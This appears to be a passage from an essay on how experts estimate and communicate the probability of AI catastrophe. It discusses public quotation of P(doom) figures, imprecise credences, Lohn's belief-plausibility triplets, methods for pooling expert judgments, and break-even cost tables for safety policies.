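After Hubinger's statement in September 2026, the argument moved to whether researchers should quote such numbers in public. Gold (2026), a software engineer, objects in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that a percentage from the head of alignment science at Anthropic sounds like an expert's measurement. Epidemiologists in the Covid debates could study populations and draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms, and he thinks nobody has anything comparable for AI extinction. He wants researchers to warn the public by explaining what could go wrong, without giving a number.

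Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, better explains why the number misleads. Most probabilities people encounter, such as the chance of rain or the odds of surviving surgery, come from a well-understood procedure. If a financial adviser said a portfolio had a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admitted to guessing, the client would be angry. Even if 0.05% was the adviser's sincere credence, the client had assumed it was calculated.

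Valentine considers four alternatives and isn't satisfied with any of them. Researchers can give their number and explain that no good models exist, but people who quote them rarely include the explanation. They can say "a small but serious chance", which leaves out the estimate. They can quote the median from a survey, which is accurate but isn't their own view. Or they can refuse to give a number and insist that the risk is far too high, which gives the listener very little information. The first alternative loses the least information, but the worry about quotation is justified. Even Shendruk (2026), who criticizes Hubinger's figure in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, gives its deadline as 2030 instead of 2036.

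Shendruk also argues that averaging many people's survey estimates turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number". Averaging cancels errors that differ from person to person, which is why the median forecast in the 2022 tournament beat most individuals on short-run questions. But it can't remove an error that everyone shares, such as one they all picked up from the same few essays.

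She also thinks talk of extinction distracts from present harms, such as the more than 1,600 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which include deepfake fraud and a self-driving car that struck a child. That may be a reason to talk about extinction less, but it doesn't affect whether the talk should include percentages, because a frightening warning without a number would be just as distracting.

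In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) asks what the number is for. He retells a story about planners at a large maker of mainframe computers who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but hadn't thought seriously about whether that power would come from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Their forecast could have been perfectly accurate and still useless to the company.

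A government that knew P(doom) was exactly 10% would still not know whether to prepare for terrorists with AI-designed viruses or for a system that escapes from a laboratory. P(doom) is therefore a poor substitute for forecasts of particular events, but the two are compatible. In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events and that the published figures may be too high or too low, but that it is very important to record them and see how they compare.

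### Sets of probabilities

Some philosophers and statisticians think a person with poor evidence should not have a single credence. They represent that person's opinion by a set of probabilities, such as every value from 1% to 20%, and call the set an imprecise credence. This may describe many people more realistically. A commenter on the forum post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* doubts that most machine-learning researchers have any state of mind that a subjective probability of AI catastrophe would represent well.

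An imprecise credence, such as a set from 1% to 20%, gives no weights to the probabilities in it, so it has no average. The humble cosmologist could get a single number, 0.43%, because his distribution gave a weight to every range of possible risks.

Someone who holds a range of probabilities updates it by applying Bayes' rule to every probability in it. After an event with a likelihood ratio of 3, a range from 1% to 20% becomes 2.9% to 43%. But a range from 0% to 100% stays the same after any such event, so someone who rules nothing out can never learn from such events. A useful range must therefore exclude some probabilities. A range from 1% to 20%, for example, excludes both 0.12% and 50%, and its limits need reasons just as a single number does.

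Decisions are harder. Suppose a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk, and its cost is as bad as adding 0.3 percentage points to the risk. It breaks even at a P(doom) of 3%, so the members of the set disagree about whether to adopt it. There are several rules for such cases:

| Rule | Verdict on the measure | A single P(doom) that would give the same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Change course only if every member of the set approves | Reject | 1% |
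| Choose the option with the better worst case | Adopt | 20% |
| Allow any option that some member ranks best | Either is permissible | None |

For this choice, the first rule amounts to using the bottom of the range and the second to using the top. Only the third uses the whole range, and it gives the person no answer. The second rule also gives no clear guidance when the measure might itself be dangerous, because both options then have a terrible worst case. For instance, restrictions on careful companies might let a careless one take the lead.

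Adam Elga uses two bets to argue that having a range of probabilities leaves people indecisive. Suppose someone's credence that AI will cause a serious accident by 2030 is a range from 10% to 80%. The first bet loses $10 if there is an accident and wins $15 if there isn't. The second, offered immediately afterwards, wins $15 if there is an accident and loses $10 if there isn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5.

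Under the third rule, the person may refuse the first bet because it loses money on average if the probability is 80%, and then refuse the second because it loses money on average if the probability is 10%. By refusing both, they turn down a guaranteed $5. A person with a single credence would never refuse both, because they would refuse the first bet only if their credence were above 60% and the second only if it were below 40%.

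Defenders can reply that a sensible person would consider both bets together. That works if the person knows the second bet is coming, but governments rarely know which choices they will face next. Defenders can also reply that poor evidence sometimes doesn't settle a choice, and that it is worse to pretend it does. This seems reasonable for a single decision, though an official still has to choose an option.

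A range is most useful when it makes these rules unnecessary. If the range is 1% to 20%, a measure that breaks even at 0.01% is worth taking at every probability in it, and a measure that breaks even at 50% is worth taking at none. In either case, the official would gain nothing from further argument about the exact number.

### Separating evidence from ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes asking experts for more than a probability. He illustrates the difference between randomness and ignorance with a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank.

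The die has three different answers to what sounds like one question. The evidence guarantees a star on one side in six, so the *Belief* in a star is 1/6. It rules out a star on two sides, which leaves a *Plausibility* of 4/6. And someone asked for a probability might note that a third of the visible sides have stars and say 1/3. Belief and Plausibility are technical terms from a theory of evidence that the mathematician Glenn Shafer published in 1976. Lohn combines them in a triplet

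[C, N, I]

where C is the support for a catastrophe, N is the support for no catastrophe, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief is C, and Plausibility is 1 − N. For the die, with a star in place of a catastrophe, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

Support for a claim and support against it can both be low, whereas the probabilities that it is true and that it is false must add up to 100%. In Lohn's courtroom example, Mrs Peacock, an 80% reliable witness, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her testimony gives 80% support for his guilt. The other 20% is the chance that her testimony is worthless, so it isn't evidence that he is innocent.

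Lohn then considers the 25% estimate that the concerned group gave at the start of the 2023 project. It could come from the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0], from people who think they have all the evidence they need and that most of it is reassuring. Or it could come from [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], from people who think they know almost nothing. The Plausibility of catastrophe is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second, and he thinks a policymaker should want to know which the experts mean.

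In one example, he compares that 25% with the skeptics' initial 0.1%. The skeptics' triplet could be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then see the same support for catastrophe, 0.05%, although their probabilities differ by a factor of 250. They would disagree only about the case against catastrophe and how much they don't know.

Lohn says only that this is mathematically possible, and the 2023 discussions make it unlikely. The concerned group thought it had strong reasons to worry, including the precedent of species that died out after humans arrived. Lohn infers from such arguments that the concerned group would probably have a high C and the skeptics a high N.

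### Turning a triplet back into a probability

The example depends on how Lohn converts a triplet into a probability. He uses

p = C / (C + N)

which leaves ignorance out entirely. For the die it gives 1/3, by assuming that the hidden sides have stars in the same proportion as the visible ones. That is a sensible guess if someone picked the three visible sides at random. For the concerned group's triplet, the same assumption takes the 0.2% of the evidence they have as a fair sample of the 99.8% they don't.

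He describes ignorance as being, in effect, a starting probability of 50%. But someone who really gave the unknown part an even chance would split it down the middle:

p = C + I / 2

The two formulas can disagree enormously:

| Case | Triplet [C, N, I] | Ignorance left out | Ignorance split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star on the die | [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 33% | 42% |
| Skeptics | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.1% | 25% |
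| Concerned group | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 25% | 50% |
| Colonel Mustard's guilt | [0.8, 0, 0.2] | 100% | 90% |
| No evidence at all | [0, 0, 1] | undefined | 50% |

With an even split, the factor of 250 between the two groups shrinks to 2. The table also shows a flaw in Lohn's formula, which gives 100% whenever there is any support for a claim and none against it. A single unreliable rumour of catastrophe would put the probability at 100% if there were no evidence against it. In the courtroom case, Lohn says that Mustard's probability of guilt is above 80% and that there is no basis for saying how far above, so he presumably wouldn't accept the formula's 100%.

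Assigning equal probabilities to unknown outcomes isn't a neutral choice either, because the result depends on how many outcomes people list. With three outcomes instead of two, the skeptics' 25% falls to about 17%. Laplace's rule, a third option for the die, gives each hidden side a 40% chance of having a star, which makes the overall probability about 37%.

The triplet therefore doesn't determine a probability without an assumption about what the missing evidence would show. A skeptic who says 0.1% but admits to lacking half of the relevant evidence is assuming that the missing half would be about as reassuring as the half they have. They may have a good reason for this, such as a long record of dangers that turned out to be harmless. Without one, 0.1% is much too confident. A listener can't tell from the number alone whether such a reason exists, so it helps to ask forecasters how much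 they think they don't know and which way they expect it to point.

It is less clear that anyone could answer the first part of that question with a number. Someone who has seen three sides of a die knows they are missing half, because a die has six. Nobody knows how many considerations bear on AI catastrophe, so an expert who reports 99.8% ignorance cannot check that it isn't 90%. Lohn admits that eliciting Belief and Plausibility is another attempt to "quantify the unknowable", and that policymakers should be as sceptical of the answers as they are of probabilities. He thinks experts might be worse at giving these answers than at giving probabilities, which they have practised. They might also be better, if it is easier to judge how reliable a source is than whether its claim is true.

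Combining several experts' judgments adds to the problem. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. Dempster's rule multiplies the parts of their triplets together, discards contradictory combinations and scales up the rest. Yager's rule counts the contradictions as ignorance. A third method, logarithmic pooling, is meant for experts who have judged the same evidence and works roughly like an average.

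| What happens to the rest of each expert's confidence | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| It all becomes ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| It all counts against catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| It all counts against catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| It counts against catastrophe, but an analyst trusts each expert only 30% | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| The same | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
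| The same | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

The same two statements of confidence give a Belief of 3% to 32%, depending on how they are combined. The first row treats the experts as independent witnesses, so there is no support only if both fail. The chance of that is 0.85 × 0.8, or 68%, which leaves a Belief of 32%. AI researchers who have read the same papers aren't independent, so pooling is usually more suitable for them.

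Lohn calls these varied and sometimes paradoxical results an important shortcoming. In a well-known paradox from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure the patient has a concussion, and each gives a 1% chance to a brain tumour. Dempster's rule combines these opinions into complete certainty that the patient has a tumour, because that is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible.

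Lohn's practical advice is much simpler than this mathematics. He wants policymakers to keep asking experts for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. Experts could answer both of these questions in words. He accepts that probability may still prove to be the best tool.

### When the difference changes a decision

Even a small change in the probability of extinction can matter a great deal. Gowers gives the example of mathematicians who reduce it by 0.1%, which he values at more than eight million expected lives. He must mean 0.1 percentage points, since eight million is about 0.1% of the world's population. If the probability is 20%, as the concerned group estimates, the mathematicians would need to remove only one part in 200 of the risk. If it is 0.12%, as the skeptics estimate, the same proportional reduction would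 save about 49,000 expected lives, which would still be a remarkable result for a few mathematicians.

The break-even formula roughly shows which policies depend on whose estimate is right. Suppose that each measure below would remove a tenth of the risk, and that extinction would cost $1 million for each of 8.2 billion people, a low value that ignores future generations.

| Cost of the measure | Break-even P(doom) | Skeptics' median (0.12%) | Concerned median (20%) |
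|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.001% | Adopt | Adopt |
| $1 trillion | 0.12% | On the line | Adopt |
| $50 trillion | 6% | Reject | Adopt |

The median skeptic and the median concerned participant should agree on safety research and testing, which belong near the top of the table. But the estimated probability of catastrophe matters a great deal when deciding whether to support a long worldwide halt to AI development, which could cost tens of trillions.

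One of the skeptics who found even a 1% risk unacceptable wrote that "there should be no difference in the policy response" to a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity. That is true of any measure that breaks even at a risk below 1%, but not of the $50 trillion measure, unless the skeptic places a much higher value on human survival than the value used in the table.

The forum essay *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* sets an even lower bar. It concludes that urgent research and precautions are warranted if there is just a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop technology that humanity can't be confident of surviving. *Big Bang, Low Bar* similarly criticises the journal *Nature* for dismissing fears about AI as scaremongering without assembling comparable expertise on the other side. Both arguments make a strong case for investigating the danger,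 which takes few resources, and a weaker case for measures with serious downsides.

At the other extreme, some estimates are too low or too uncertain to justify even the cheapest measure in the table. The lowest final forecast among the skeptics was 0.0001%, about a tenth of that measure's break-even probability. *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* argues that people should not be swayed by enormous losses until they have a lower limit for the probability that they are confident in and have searched for other dangers with expected losses as large. A range that starts at zero can't provide such a limit.

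A policymaker also needs to know how much a measure would change the risk, and a P(doom) doesn't contain that information. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay used asteroids to illustrate the problem. If people were certain to deflect any asteroid on course for Earth, the probability of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but people would still need to deflect them. Climate scientists can avoid this problem by estimating what would happen without efforts to cut emissions. The reader doubted that anyone could do the same for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of improving the product. A forecaster may therefore give a low P(doom) because they think AI is safe, or because they expect people to work very hard on making it safe.

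The share of an estimate that rests on ignorance matters most when someone can learn more before acting. Suppose two advisers both put P(doom) at 10%, and the government is considering the $50 trillion measure, which breaks even at 6%. The first thinks no further research would change the 10%. The second thinks the true risk is equally likely to be zero or 20%, and that a two-year study would reveal which. If the government must decide today, both should recommend the measure. If waiting two years would add little danger, the second should recommend doing the study first, because there is an even chance that it would show the risk is zero and save the $50 trillion.
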